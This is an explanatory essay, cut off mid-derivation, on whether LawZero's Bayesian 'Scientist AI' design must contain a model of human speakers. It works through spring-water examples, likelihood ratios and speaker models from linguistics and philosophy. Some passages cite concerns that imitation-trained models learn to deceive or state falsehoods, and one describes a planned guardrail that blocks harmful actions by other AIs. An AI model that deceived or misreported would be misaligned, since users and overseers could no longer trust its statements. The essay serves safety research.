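# Whether an AI that answers with Bayesian probabilities still has to model human speakers

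## Two ways to answer questions from human text

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of human writing by predicting how each text continues. Some researchers want to use much the same writing to train a system to estimate how probable it is that a statement is true, given all the evidence. The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. Bengio and his colleagues hope that such a system would be honest, whereas one that imitates people might not be. Their critics doubt that estimating what is true can be fully separated from predicting what people write, because nearly all of the evidence is text that someone chose to write.

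Suppose a spring has a reputation for relieving gout. Let X be the claim that its water does so. Guidebooks from the 1890s praise the water, and the hotel next door still does. Two doctors have called X nonsense, and several hundred forum posts are divided on it. Someone asks an AI system trained on all of these texts whether X is true.

### Predicting what people would write

Next-token imitation means training a model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in human text, so that its answers follow what people would write. During training, the model receives the opening of a real text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the token the author actually wrote slightly more probable. After many rounds of training, the model can be used to generate text. A program draws a token according to the model's probabilities,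 adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

Suppose we ask the network whether the spring water relieves gout, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. That number estimates how often "yes" comes next in human texts that begin this way, not how likely the water is to relieve gout. Putting a paragraph from a hotel brochure before the question may raise the number to 0.95, and a paragraph from a medical journal may lower it to 0.1, even though the water hasn't changed. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe how the context evokes a persona, or type of person, and the model continues the text as that type of person would.

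Wording also affects the figure. People can express X in dozens of ways, and the probability of each wording as a string of tokens depends partly on how common the phrasing is. A well-supported claim in clumsy words can therefore score lower than a popular falsehood in familiar ones. This is why Bengio and colleagues insist on separating the probability of an event from the probability that someone chooses a particular sequence of words to describe it.

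Better forecasting doesn't solve the problem, since a perfect forecaster of human text would also predict the mistakes people make. The same 2025 paper gives the example of adding the instruction "only make true statements" to the prompt. In the training data, some people who were given exactly that instruction lied anyway, and others were mistaken, so a faithful imitator will sometimes follow the instruction with a falsehood.

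People write plenty of true things, so what they would write is often a good guide to what is true, and on most everyday questions the two hardly differ. A commercial chatbot is also trained to do more than imitate human text. After the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, its developers use reinforcement learning to reward responses that people rate highly. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that this moves the model from the most probable responses towards the ones people say they want. Neither stage has the truth of X as its target.

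### Averaging over explanations

Posterior-predictive answering means answering a question with a probability averaged over all explanations of the data, each weighted by how well the data support it. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics and is much older than LLMs.

Suppose somebody finally runs a trial at the spring. Eight people with gout drink the water, and five feel better within a week. To keep things simple, we consider only two theories. The first is that the water works and each patient has a 60% chance of feeling better. The second is that the water does nothing and each patient has a 30% chance of feeling better anyway.

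The *prior* is the probability of a theory before the data come in. Miracle springs have a poor record, so let the prior be 0.2 for "works" and 0.8 for "does nothing". The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis were true. If the water works, the chance of exactly five recoveries among eight patients is about 0.28; if it does nothing, the chance is about 0.05. The *posterior* is the probability of a theory after the data, and one gets it by multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the results add up to one:

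$$P(\text{theory} \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \text{theory})\, P(\text{theory})}{\sum_{\text{all theories}} P(D \mid \text{theory}')\, P(\text{theory}')}$$

Here D is the data, and the vertical bar means "given". The posterior for "works" is about 0.60, which is triple the probability before the trial but still leaves considerable doubt that the water works.

Now comes a ninth patient. Will she feel better? The first theory gives her a 60% chance and the second a 30% chance, and nobody knows which theory is right. The *posterior predictive* is the average of the two answers, weighted by the posterior: 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.3, or about 0.48. In general form,

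$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\text{all theories}} P(y \mid x, \text{theory})\, P(\text{theory} \mid D)$$

where y is the statement in question and x is whatever context the questioner supplies. In words: ask every theory how probable y is in context x, then give each theory's answer as much weight as the data have earned it. If the question is simply whether X is true, each theory in the example answers with a flat 1 or 0, and the sum comes out at 0.60, the posterior of the theory on which the water works.

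A realistic case has infinitely many possible theories and needs a rule for setting their priors. Bengio and colleagues let the prior fall exponentially with a theory's length, measured in the bits it takes to write down. Ten extra bits cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024, so a longer theory has to fit the data better to end up as probable as a shorter one. They also argue that averaging over theories is safer. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action will do harm. Ordinary training may settle on either theory, more or less by chance, while the average still gives the harm some probability.

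Nobody can compute the sum over all theories exactly, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate it. Even an exact posterior predictive can be wrong, because it depends on the prior and the data. A poor prior or too little data will produce a poor answer.

Most disputes have no trial data to draw on. For the spring, D would consist of guidebooks, brochures, comments from two irritated doctors and forum posts. The same formula applies, but someone has to decide what it means to treat a hotel brochure as data.

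### Scientist AI from 2025 to 2026

The February 2025 paper described Scientist AI, without equations, as a system in two parts. A *world model* would generate causal theories to explain a set of observations. An *inference machine* would take a question with its context and return the posterior predictive probability of an answer. The motive was safety. People have goals, protect themselves and sometimes deceive, and a system that learns to continue their writing may learn to do the same. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, compares an AI that imitates people to an actor and Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

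The 2025 paper already contained the central idea of the later design. When a sentence X appears in a body of text, "someone wrote X" is true even if X is false. The system should therefore take "someone wrote X" as the observation, and treat X itself as one possible cause of it, alongside others such as the author's intentions. X then becomes a *latent variable*, a quantity that is never observed and must be inferred from other data. The concern behind this came from research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred rather than what people would say.

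For a while Bengio called the rewriting of the data "truthification". He uses the name in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he describes taking the data that companies use for today's leading models and turning all of it into true statements. By 2026 the name had changed to "contextualization". In July of that year LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a much more formal treatment with definitions, numbered requirements and proofs. LawZero's accompanying press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents it as a formal safety case. The inference machine is now called the *Predictor*, and a component called the *Explainer* proposes the explanations.

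In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a funding commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article of November 2026. For now, the argument is mostly about a design that hasn't been built. The first product would be a guardrail, a system that estimates the risk that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

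### From a raw text to a probability

The process begins with contextualization, which rewrites raw data so that each record is marked as either a verified fact or a communication act. A *communication act* records that a named source said or wrote something, along with details such as the venue and date, and leaves open whether the statement is true. The hotel's brochure would become something like "The Spring Hotel's 2024 brochure stated: the water relieves gout." Contextualization treats greetings and matters of taste the same way, turning "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, into "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which must be one or the other.

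The designers write statements about the world itself in a different form, which they call *factual syntax*. In the training data, they reserve it for verified records, whose truth someone can establish without relying on a speaker: direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have been run, and proofs. They treat everything else as a communication act by default. Bengio says in his talk that this includes claims in scientific papers.

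The example in the 2026 paper comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ explains gravity by saying that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. For an LLM, this sentence is text to continue. The contextualized data record only that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated it in 2025. Whether the Earth accelerates upward becomes a latent variable, and Bengio and colleagues expect the system to give the claim a negligible probability because it fits so badly with the rest of the data. The data include details about the source so that the system can learn which sources are reliable.

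The line between the two kinds of record is not always clear. The definition allows factual syntax for measurements, program outputs and proofs, and the designers say that published theories are communication acts, so the system need not take the current scientific consensus as ground truth. But their own example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which looks more like a very successful theory than a measurement. They also allow the pipeline's builders to give some scientific statements a factual meaning. Somebody will have to draw this line many times, and the 2026 paper lists requirements that any contextualization method must satisfy but gives no finished algorithm.

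The Predictor is the part of Scientist AI that gives the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the design, gives the sample input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output 0.05. That number is meant to approximate the posterior predictive, which is the probability of the statement given the context in the query and the entire contextualized dataset. The designers require a training objective that reaches its minimum only when the Predictor's answers match the posterior exactly. They also intend to train the Predictor from scratch rather than from an LLM, although they argue that ordinary next-token predictions could in principle still be recovered from it.

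Factual syntax marks verified records, but it also expresses hypotheses, and this second use is more important for questions like X. When "The water relieves gout" is written in factual syntax as a hypothesis, it is a claim about the world. We don't know whether it is true, but a user can ask the Predictor how probable it is. The user can also ask how probable it is that a particular doctor said so. The same trained Predictor handles both queries, and the wording determines whether the answer is about gout or about the doctor. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, suggests that a public version should accept only queries in the factual form.

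The Predictor can answer in a single pass through the network. It can also work with the Explainer, the part of Scientist AI that proposes unobserved statements which could explain the data. For a question about the spring, the Explainer might propose "the water contains a compound that reduces inflammation" and "gout attacks usually fade within a week anyway". The Predictor then estimates how probable each of these is, and how probable X is if they are true or false. The system repeats this with several sets of proposals and averages the results. This roughly approximates the sum over theories, using a few well-chosen statements in place of an endless list. Bengio and colleagues compare a good proposal to a proof sketch, which can make a mathematician more confident of a conjecture than a first impression would. The Explainer only proposes statements to consider, and all the probabilities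 come from the Predictor.

### The rule that puts X among the causes

One gap in this scheme is that the data contain hardly any verified records for most subjects. Bengio's list of such subjects, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, includes what people want, psychology, history and society, where the only evidence is usually people's conflicting statements. A Predictor trained on this material would get a lot of practice with "A wrote X" and almost none with "X", so its answers to factual queries on those subjects might mean very little.

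The designers' remedy is Requirement 4.6 of the 2026 paper. Whenever a query involves a communication act that asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the latent variables it uses to explain the act. It may add any others. To explain why the hotel's brochure praises the water, the Explainer might propose that the hotel wants guests, or that its owner once had gout and recovered. It must also include whether the water relieves gout, even if it would not have done so unprompted.

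To see what this does in training, take the simplest case, in which X is the only latent variable. The probability of the record then splits into two parts by an ordinary rule of probability:

$$P(\text{A wrote X}) = P(\text{A wrote X} \mid X)\,P(X) + P(\text{A wrote X} \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X)$$

Because A did write X, training adjusts the network to make the left-hand side large. To calculate the left-hand side this way, the network has to assign a value to P(X), so training on each record also adjusts that value. Repeating this over every guidebook and forum post trains the network to use factual syntax on a subject with no verified records. Training an LLM directly on the text doesn't do this, because next-token training doesn't require a separate probability that the water works.

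Under this rule, the network has to commit to a probability for the claim underlying a statement, not to the claim's truth, as Bengio told 80,000 Hours. In his flat Earth example, however many people say that the Earth is flat, the system may find that the psychology and culture of a group with false beliefs explain those statements better, given everything else in the data about the planet. For the spring, it might conclude that the guidebook writers copied from one another and the hotel wanted guests, or that so many visitors wrote about the water because it works.

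Critics object that the Predictor cannot use human texts to weigh one theory against another without a model of how people come to write what they write, because the likelihood of the texts under a theory is the probability that people would have written them if the theory were true. They add that such a model also assigns probabilities to what people would write next, so the system that Bengio and his colleagues propose as the alternative to imitation contains an imitation model.

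## The argument that text is evidence only through a model of its speakers

The critics' argument about imitation depends on a more modest claim, that a Bayesian system can learn from human text only if it has some model of the people who produced it. The argument for this claim has three premises.

1. On most questions people care about, the data are mainly what people said or wrote.
2. A text changes the probability of a claim X only through a ratio: the probability of the text if X is true, divided by its probability if X is false.
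3. That ratio is a claim about speakers.

It follows that on most questions a system that gives posterior-predictive answers depends on a *speaker model*, an account, explicit or implicit, of how probable it is that people write a given text in a given state of the world. ("Speaker" includes anyone who writes.)

Bengio granted the first premise in his remarks to 80,000 Hours about psychology, history and society. He and his colleagues write much the same about most real-world data outside formal science. They count people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things nobody can observe directly, so more research wouldn't help, and the system can only infer how probable they are.

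However, the premise is about how many of the records come from speakers, and a few measurements can outweigh many opinions. We would learn more about the spring from a trial with eight hundred patients than from every guidebook published since 1890. The premise matters most for questions on which nobody has run a trial or could run one.

### One sentence, several answers

The second premise follows from Bayes' rule in two lines. Write T for the text. The rule gives the probability of X after reading T, and also the probability that X is false:

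$$P(X \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(T)}, \qquad P(\text{not } X \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X)}{P(T)}$$

Dividing one by the other removes P(T):

$$\frac{P(X \mid T)}{P(\text{not } X \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid X)}{P(T \mid \text{not } X)} \times \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)}$$

The left side gives the odds of X after reading the text, and the term at the far right gives the odds before. The text appears only in the fraction between them, the *likelihood ratio*, so a post's length, confident tone or beautiful argument can change the odds only by changing that fraction.

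Let X again be the claim that the spring water relieves gout, with a prior of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. A former guest of the hotel writes "The water relieves gout" on a forum. Suppose guests like her would write this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 even if it were false, since gout attacks fade anyway and people on holiday tend to be generous. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability of X rises to 0.43.

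Suppose five guests write the same sentence independently, meaning that once we know whether the water works, what one guest wrote doesn't help us predict what another will write. The ratios then multiply, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, and the probability rises to 0.98. But if four of the five posts are copies of the first, made by people who paste whatever they find, then once the first post exists, the copies will appear whether the water works or not. Each copy therefore has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.43.

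| Who wrote "The water relieves gout" | Likelihood ratio | Probability of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One guest (0.9 if true, 0.3 if false) | 3 | 0.43 |
| Five such guests, independently | 243 | 0.98 |
| One such guest and four people copying her | 3 | 0.43 |
| Any number of guests who would write it equally often either way | 1 | 0.20 |
| One contrarian (0.3 if true, 0.9 if false) | 1/3 | 0.08 |

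The prior is the same in every row and so is the sentence. Five independent posts and one post with four copies may even be identical down to the last comma. All the differences in the right-hand column come from assumptions about who wrote the sentence and why. (Real guests are rarely either fully independent or pure copyists, because they read the same guidebooks and can share the same mistakes.)

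Silence is evidence in the same way. If a guest of the first kind has the chance to write the sentence, the probability that she doesn't is 0.1 if the water works and 0.7 if it doesn't. The ratio is one seventh, so her silence lowers the probability of X to 0.03. For a guest who never posts anything, the ratio would be 1, and her silence would leave the probability of X unchanged.

"Not X" also covers many different worlds in which the water doesn't work. In some of them the guests are honestly mistaken, and in others the hotel pays for reviews. The probability of the text if X is false is an average over all of these, so becoming more suspicious of the hotel can change our answer even if we learn nothing new about the water. Say we come to think there is an even chance that the hotel pays, in which case the post would appear with probability 0.9 whether or not the water works. The average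 for "not X" rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.5, and the probability of X drops from 0.43 to 0.27.

### Why the ratio is about people

For the forum post to exist in a world where the water works, a guest has to notice an improvement, attribute it to the water, want to tell strangers and choose those words. The post then has to get past the forum's moderators and into a dataset. Each step has a probability, and P(T | X) combines them. The third premise is that the water's effect on gout comes in only at the start, and everything after that depends on what people notice, believe, want and say, and on which of their writings other people keep.

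Different people can produce the same ratio. One guest may always write what she believes, and believe the water works 90% of the time when it does and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Another may know whether the water works, but forget to post 10% of the time when it does and exaggerate 30% of the time when it doesn't. A post from either guest is equally strong evidence about gout. But if the hotel starts offering a free night for every kind word, the exaggerator's posts become much weaker evidence, while the honest guest's don't. To keep its answers right when circumstances change, a system needs some information about why the ratio is 3.

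It is hard to see how a system could avoid having any view of speakers. If it believes every post, it treats the probability that a guest writes a falsehood as zero. If it ignores every post, it treats guests as people who write the same things whatever is true. Both are bad models of speakers. Even an engineer who never thinks about speakers will end up with some likelihood ratio for each text, because any change in the odds implies one.

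Bengio and colleagues rely on the same point in arguing for their design. They expect the theories that come to dominate the posterior to explain much of what people write by facts, and not only by other statements, because states of the world generally cause people's beliefs, which then cause what they write. A theory that includes the relevant fact therefore makes the observed statements more probable than a theory that leaves them unexplained. A single fact about a chemical compound, for example, might explain statements by many people in many settings. Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption that still has to be tested. The assumption is about speakers, and it holds well for people reporting whether it is raining, who have usually looked out of the window, but less well for people describing what happens after death.

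Despite their dispute, the designers and the critics both accept that the system must work out how people's statements depend on the facts.

### Speaker models that researchers have written down

Psychologists and computer scientists have built explicit models of speakers for years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI safety. These models make it easier to see what the likelihood contains.

An early and very small one comes from Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. A speaker wants to pick out one of several objects with a single word, and a listener has to guess which object is meant. In their model the listener applies Bayes' rule:

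$$P(\text{object} \mid \text{word}) \propto P(\text{word} \mid \text{object}) \times P(\text{object})$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. P(object) is how likely people are to talk about that object, before we hear which word they use. P(word | object) is the speaker model, in which speakers try to be informative. They choose among the words that fit the object, each with a probability inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits.

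Suppose a speaker is referring to a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and says "blue". A listener who knew only what the words mean would give each blue object a probability of 0.5. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so she would say "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square had no word that fit only that object, and would say "blue" half the time. If all three objects are equally likely topics, the listener should give the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. The difference comes entirely from considering what else the speaker might have said.

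Frank and Goodman compared the model with people's bets. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use, and their average bets had a correlation of 0.98 with the speaker model. A second group, told only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, bet on which object the speaker meant. Their bets supplied the prior. A third group of 263 made the same bet after hearing the actual word. The prior alone barely predicted the third group's bets (a correlation of 0.19, which could easily be chance). Multiplying the prior by the speaker model gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.99 with those bets, or 0.87 without the easy cases where the model predicted 0 or 100.

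This approach became known as Rational Speech Act theory. Unger and Buschmeier (2025) report in *Conversational Implicatures* that researchers have since extended it from simple reference games to much more complex exchanges, including conversational reasoning with syllogisms. Unger and Buschmeier want to use similar Bayesian methods for implicatures, which are things a speaker conveys without saying them. If you ask a guest whether the water helped her gout and she replies that the hotel has a lovely garden, you will probably think less of the water. Her reply doesn't mention gout, but it is evidence against the water because people whose gout has cleared up don't usually answer that way.

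The speakers in the word game are helpful and know which object they mean. Interpreting a hotel brochure requires a model that allows for other motives. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want from what they do and say. The system proposes several combinations of beliefs and goals that a person might have, uses an LLM to estimate how probable the person's behaviour would be under each, and applies Bayes' rule. When the behaviour is an utterance, the LLM estimates its probability given the speaker's belief and goal, and the researchers' instructions for doing so include a simple theory of honesty. Under this theory, an utterance is likely if it reflects the belief of a speaker who wants to help, or differs from the belief of one who wants to hinder.

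What you can infer from a statement about the speaker's belief depends on her goal. Suppose someone says that the milk is in the fridge, and you had thought it equally likely that she believed this or the opposite. Suppose also that helpful speakers state their actual belief 90% of the time, hindering speakers do so 10% of the time, and both otherwise state the opposite. If you think there is an 80% chance that she is helpful, you should now give a probability of 0.74 that she believes the milk is in the fridge, but if you think there is an 80% chance that she wants to hinder you, you should give 0.26. To infer whether the milk is actually there, you also have to consider whether she has looked.

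On five sets of test questions about people's beliefs and goals, AutoToM averaged 81% correct, while GPT-4o, the 2024 model that supplied its estimates, averaged 63% when the researchers asked it the questions directly. On the set where characters both talk to one another and act, and some questions ask what one character thinks another wants, the scores were 81% and 64%. The comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the rule about honesty contributed. It suggests that breaking the problem into explicit probabilities can help even when the probabilities come from the same LLM. Zhang and colleagues note that the LLM's estimates can be inaccurate when several of the proposed beliefs or goals are similar.

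The system closest to the situation of the spring, with some direct evidence and some advice from other people, learns to play video games. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, gave players ten games in which everything appears as coloured squares, so that a player has to discover what kills, what scores and how to win. The researchers' model considers possible sets of rules, each in the form of a small program, and weighs them by

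$$P(\text{rules} \mid \text{experience, advice}) \propto P(\text{experience} \mid \text{rules}) \times P(\text{advice} \mid \text{rules}) \times P(\text{rules})$$

To get the first factor on the right, the model replays its own moves in a simulation of the candidate rules and counts how often the events it actually saw occur. The second factor is the speaker model. The researchers give an LLM a description of the candidate rules, prompt it to write advice for a future player, and take the probability it assigns to the exact message that a previous player wrote. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" comes out as more probable under rules in which yellow kills than under rules in which it doesn't. (The same LLM also writes the model's own advice to later players, which is the kind of double use that worries critics of Scientist AI.)

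Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM is not an accurate model of human speakers. They argue that it doesn't have to be, because only the differences in likelihood between sets of rules affect the result. This follows from the derivation above. The probability of any exact thirty-word message is tiny, but the same tiny factor appears under every set of rules and cancels. A system can therefore be very bad at predicting how people phrase things and still learn from them, as long as it is roughly right about how much more often they would say something if it were true.

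Messages from human players lowered the model's median number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.25, and the same kind of advice lowered human players' median from 4 to 2.25. But 11% of the messages contained mistakes, and the speaker model had no good way to allow for them. It gives the probability that someone who *believes* the candidate rules would write the message, so using it in effect amounts to assuming that the writer knew the real rules. In one game, a player wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The model and the human who received this warning never touched green blocks in the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average. The researchers conclude that such models will need a way to judge how reliable advice is, which would amount to a better speaker model.

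### What philosophers say about testimony

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) note in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that much of what we believe we know comes from the testimony of others. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what entitles us to believe such testimony, and some of their positions bear directly on the second premise.

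David Hume held that we trust testimony because experience has shown us how often it matches the facts. Philosophers now use *reductionism* for views like his, which justify belief in testimony through perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that anti-reductionists hold that testimony justifies belief in its own right, and that they typically offer reasons for accepting it that don't depend on experience. A child, after all, believes much of what she hears long before she could have checked anyone's record.

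A Bayesian system that follows Hume's position learns the likelihood ratio from cases where it can compare what people said with what was true. The nearest Bayesian equivalent to anti-reductionism is to start with ratios above 1, before seeing any record of speakers' accuracy. The system still has a model of the speaker, but the model comes from a different source.

The assurance view is a more radical challenge. It holds that a person who tells you something gives you her word, and that her word gives you a reason to believe it in a way that mere evidence doesn't. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, contrasts this with what he calls evidentialism, the view that testimony gives a hearer reason to believe something by giving evidence for it. The second premise assumes evidentialism. If the assurance view is right about friends talking to each other, Bayes' rule leaves out part of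 what happens between them. But the view is difficult to apply to Scientist AI. If the guest on the forum gave her word to anyone, she gave it to other people with gout, not to a program that would read her post years later along with billions of others. The program can only treat her post as data in its calculations.

Philosophers who do treat testimony as evidence have worked out the mathematics in some detail. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares several Bayesian models, including a well-known one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In their model, a reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable one says yes with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. Suppose our forum guest has a 60% chance of being reliable, and if she is unreliable, she has a 75% chance of praising the water whether or not it works. She will then praise it with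 probability 0.9 if it works and 0.3 if it doesn't, which are the numbers we started with.

In the model, the probability that the guest is reliable also falls, from 0.60 to 0.29, because her claim was improbable. Collins and colleagues find that people, too, use their opinion of a source to judge a message and use the message to revise their opinion of the source. Other models of testimony make different assumptions, for example that a source may be systematically wrong and not just random, and Merdes and colleagues show that even subtle differences in assumptions make the models behave differently. There is no standard speaker model that the builders of an AI system could adopt.

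### Learning from measurements and proofs alone

The critics' argument would fail if a system could answer the questions people care about without judging how far to trust what anyone says. A system could try to do this by discarding the communication acts and keeping only the verified records.

In some domains, a system can check a claim directly and doesn't need a model of the speaker. A proof that passes a proof checker is valid whether it comes from a professor, a crank or a random-text generator. The system can likewise use the output of a program it has run itself. In the video games, the model of Colas and colleagues solved all ten games within ten lives without any advice, while the median human player solved nine. Advice made learning faster and safer, but the model didn't need it, because it could walk into the yellow square and see what happened.

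For gout, a trial can do something comparable. The results from the eight patients in the earlier example raised the probability that the water works from 0.2 to 0.6 without any evidence from the guidebooks. But we counted a patient as a success if she felt better within a week, and the only way to find out how she felt was to ask her. Patients who have paid for a week at a spa may be reluctant to say that it did nothing. The researchers could instead measure the swelling in her toe, which would require a model of the measuring device rather than of the patient, but no such device exists for pain, which is what she cares about.

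A measurement also reaches the system through people, usually a laboratory that records it in a file and someone who decides that the file is trustworthy. In the formal framework of Bengio and colleagues, only true statements enter the data as observations. Marking a reading as a verified fact therefore assumes that the laboratory has zero probability of reporting a false value. This is close to right for a good laboratory, and the designers acknowledge that the pipeline will occasionally make errors and suggest checks on data quality. But it is still an assumption about the people in the laboratory.

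The main drawback of excluding testimony is that the system would have little except its prior to go on when asked what a dead politician intended, whether a village was happy or what most voters want. Nobody can go back to the 1890s to take better measurements. LawZero's design keeps the testimony and can use the verified records to help judge which speakers to believe.

### Training on claims with known answers

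A cleverer approach is to take many claims whose truth we know, train an ordinary classifier to predict that truth from what people said about them, and then apply the classifier to claims whose truth we don't know. This is close to how Wiblin described Scientist AI in the 80,000 Hours interview. It appears to avoid likelihoods altogether, because the classifier predicts truth directly from the text without estimating how probable the text was.

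Suppose the training set has 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true, and the people commenting on them behave like our forum guests. They assert 180 of the 200 true claims and 240 of the 800 false ones. Of the 420 asserted claims, 180 are true, or 43%. A classifier that learns to answer "0.43" when someone asserts a claim will be calibrated on this material. It will give the Bayesian answer without representing the rates at which people assert true and false claims, 0.9 and 0.3.

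The classifier can't recover those numbers. An answer of 0.43, when a fifth of the claims are true, implies a likelihood ratio of 3. But speakers who assert true claims 60% of the time and false ones 20% of the time would give the same ratio, and so would many others. The ratio therefore doesn't determine how often people speak up, let alone what words they would use. To this extent the escape succeeds, and it limits the third premise. Text is evidence through a ratio that depends on speakers, but a system can have the ratio without being able to predict what speakers will say. This matters for whether a speaker model has to be an imitation model.

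The classifier still depends on how people behave, however, so it can give wrong answers on a new subject. Suppose that in another field people assert half of the true claims and half of the false ones. Among 1,000 claims, again with 200 true, they would assert 100 true ones and 400 false ones. The right answer after hearing an assertion would be 0.20, but the classifier would still give 0.43. It will also be wrong if speakers keep their original habits but more of the claims are true. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were true, the right answer would be 0.75.

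This is a serious problem because subjects with known answers, such as arithmetic, yesterday's weather and the results of finished elections, are unusual. People have less reason to lie about them because they can be caught, and they tend to correct their mistakes. A classifier that has learnt how people talk about things anyone can check may greatly overestimate the reliability of what they say about miracle springs, and even more so about politics.

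Adding details about who made each statement, in what kind of publication and with what at stake can improve the classifier. It might learn that hotels overstate the size of their rooms, which anyone can check, and apply the lesson to what hotels say about their water. This is a sensible inference, and the one Hume recommended, but it works only to the extent that hoteliers who exaggerate about their rooms also exaggerate about what their water does for gout. The classifier therefore relies on a regularity in how hoteliers speak. Its model of speakers is implicit and covers only ratios, but its answers are no better than that model.

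Bengio replied to Wiblin that known answers are too scarce to be enough on their own, so Scientist AI also needs the rule that puts X among the causes of "A wrote X". But that rule depends on how probable it is that A would write X if X is true and if X is false. A classifier can do without these likelihoods, but the designers bring them back when they move beyond claims with known answers.

### Asking people to judge the theories

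A third approach has people judge the theories. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it as "learning the prior", and a later variant is called imitative generalization. Christiano worried that a neural network might fit its training cases in a way that no sensible person would expect to carry over to new ones, so he wanted people's sense of what is plausible to guide the choice of theory.

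In outline, the system searches for a text Z that sets out background knowledge: general principles, rough estimates, perhaps a theory of gout. Human judges do two things with it. They say how plausible Z is before seeing any data, and, taking Z as given, they say how probable each observed answer y was for its question x. The system looks for the Z that maximizes

$$\log P_{\text{judge}}(Z) + \sum_{(x,\,y)} \log P_{\text{judge}}(y \mid x, Z)$$

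The first term is a prior and the sum is a log-likelihood, so the search finds the background text Z with the highest posterior probability. Human judges supply both the prior and the likelihoods. They consider how likely one item at a time is given a candidate Z, so no judge has to read all the data. Even this would take people too long at scale, so a model is trained to predict their judgements. The judges then use the selected Z to answer new questions, and another model is trained to answer as they would.

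The proposal has a practical difficulty unrelated to speakers. *Notes on learning the prior*, a commentary on Christiano's idea, emphasizes that it is unclear how to represent these background texts, or "background models". They would have to contain roughly everything a large network can learn from the data and still be possible for a person to assess.

Suppose someone solves that, and suppose the data include the hotel's brochure. The judge reads a version of Z on which the water does nothing for gout, and has to say how probable it is that the brochure would recommend the water for gout anyway. She knows about hotels, so she answers 95%. For a version of Z on which the water works, she answers 97%. The ratio is barely above 1, so the brochure rightly has little effect on the outcome. But the judge got that ratio by using what she knows about hotels as a model of the speaker, and the network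 that learns to predict her judgements has to reproduce that model.

One could exclude brochures and forum posts from the data and use only verified outcomes, such as whether the swelling in a patient's toe went down. The judge then no longer has to think about hotels when she estimates likelihoods, but she still has to say, before seeing the outcomes, how plausible it is that spring water relieves gout. When there are few verified outcomes, that opinion will largely determine the answer, and she probably formed it from what other people told her.

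## In what sense the world model contains an imitation model

A speaker model and an imitation model are not obviously the same thing. A hotel inspector may know how far to trust each hotel's brochure without being able to write a convincing one herself. The critics say that Scientist AI's model of the world would contain an imitation model all the same, and whether they are right depends on what "contain" means. It could mean at least three things:

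- Recovery: by asking the system suitable questions, someone could get from it a probability distribution over what people would write next.
- Simulation: while computing an answer, the system works through what some person believes, wants and would say.
- Imitation in the answers: when someone asks whether the spring water relieves gout, the system answers as a person would.

Bengio proposed Scientist AI because he was worried about imitation in the answers. Recovery is by far the easiest of the three properties to establish, so it is important to know whether a system that allows recovery must also have the other two.

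### Getting the next word out of the Predictor

Bengio and colleagues, who designed the Predictor, argue in Claim 4.9 of their 2026 paper that any Predictor that approximates its training target well keeps enough information to recover ordinary next-token predictions. An LLM gives a probability for every possible next token, but the Predictor gives probabilities only for statements that are true or false. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a statement for each opening and possible next token. The statement is true if the author wrote any one of the complete texts that start with that opening and continue with that token.

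Say the Spring Hotel is printing a new brochure. It might write "Our water relieves gout", "Our water relieves gout and boredom", or any number of other things that start the same way. A statement that joined all of these with "or" would be absurdly long, but it amounts to "The brochure begins: Our water relieves", and the Predictor can give a probability for that. Write w for the opening and t for the next token. Then

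$$P(t \mid w) = \frac{P(\text{the text begins with } w \text{ followed by } t)}{P(\text{the text begins with } w)}$$

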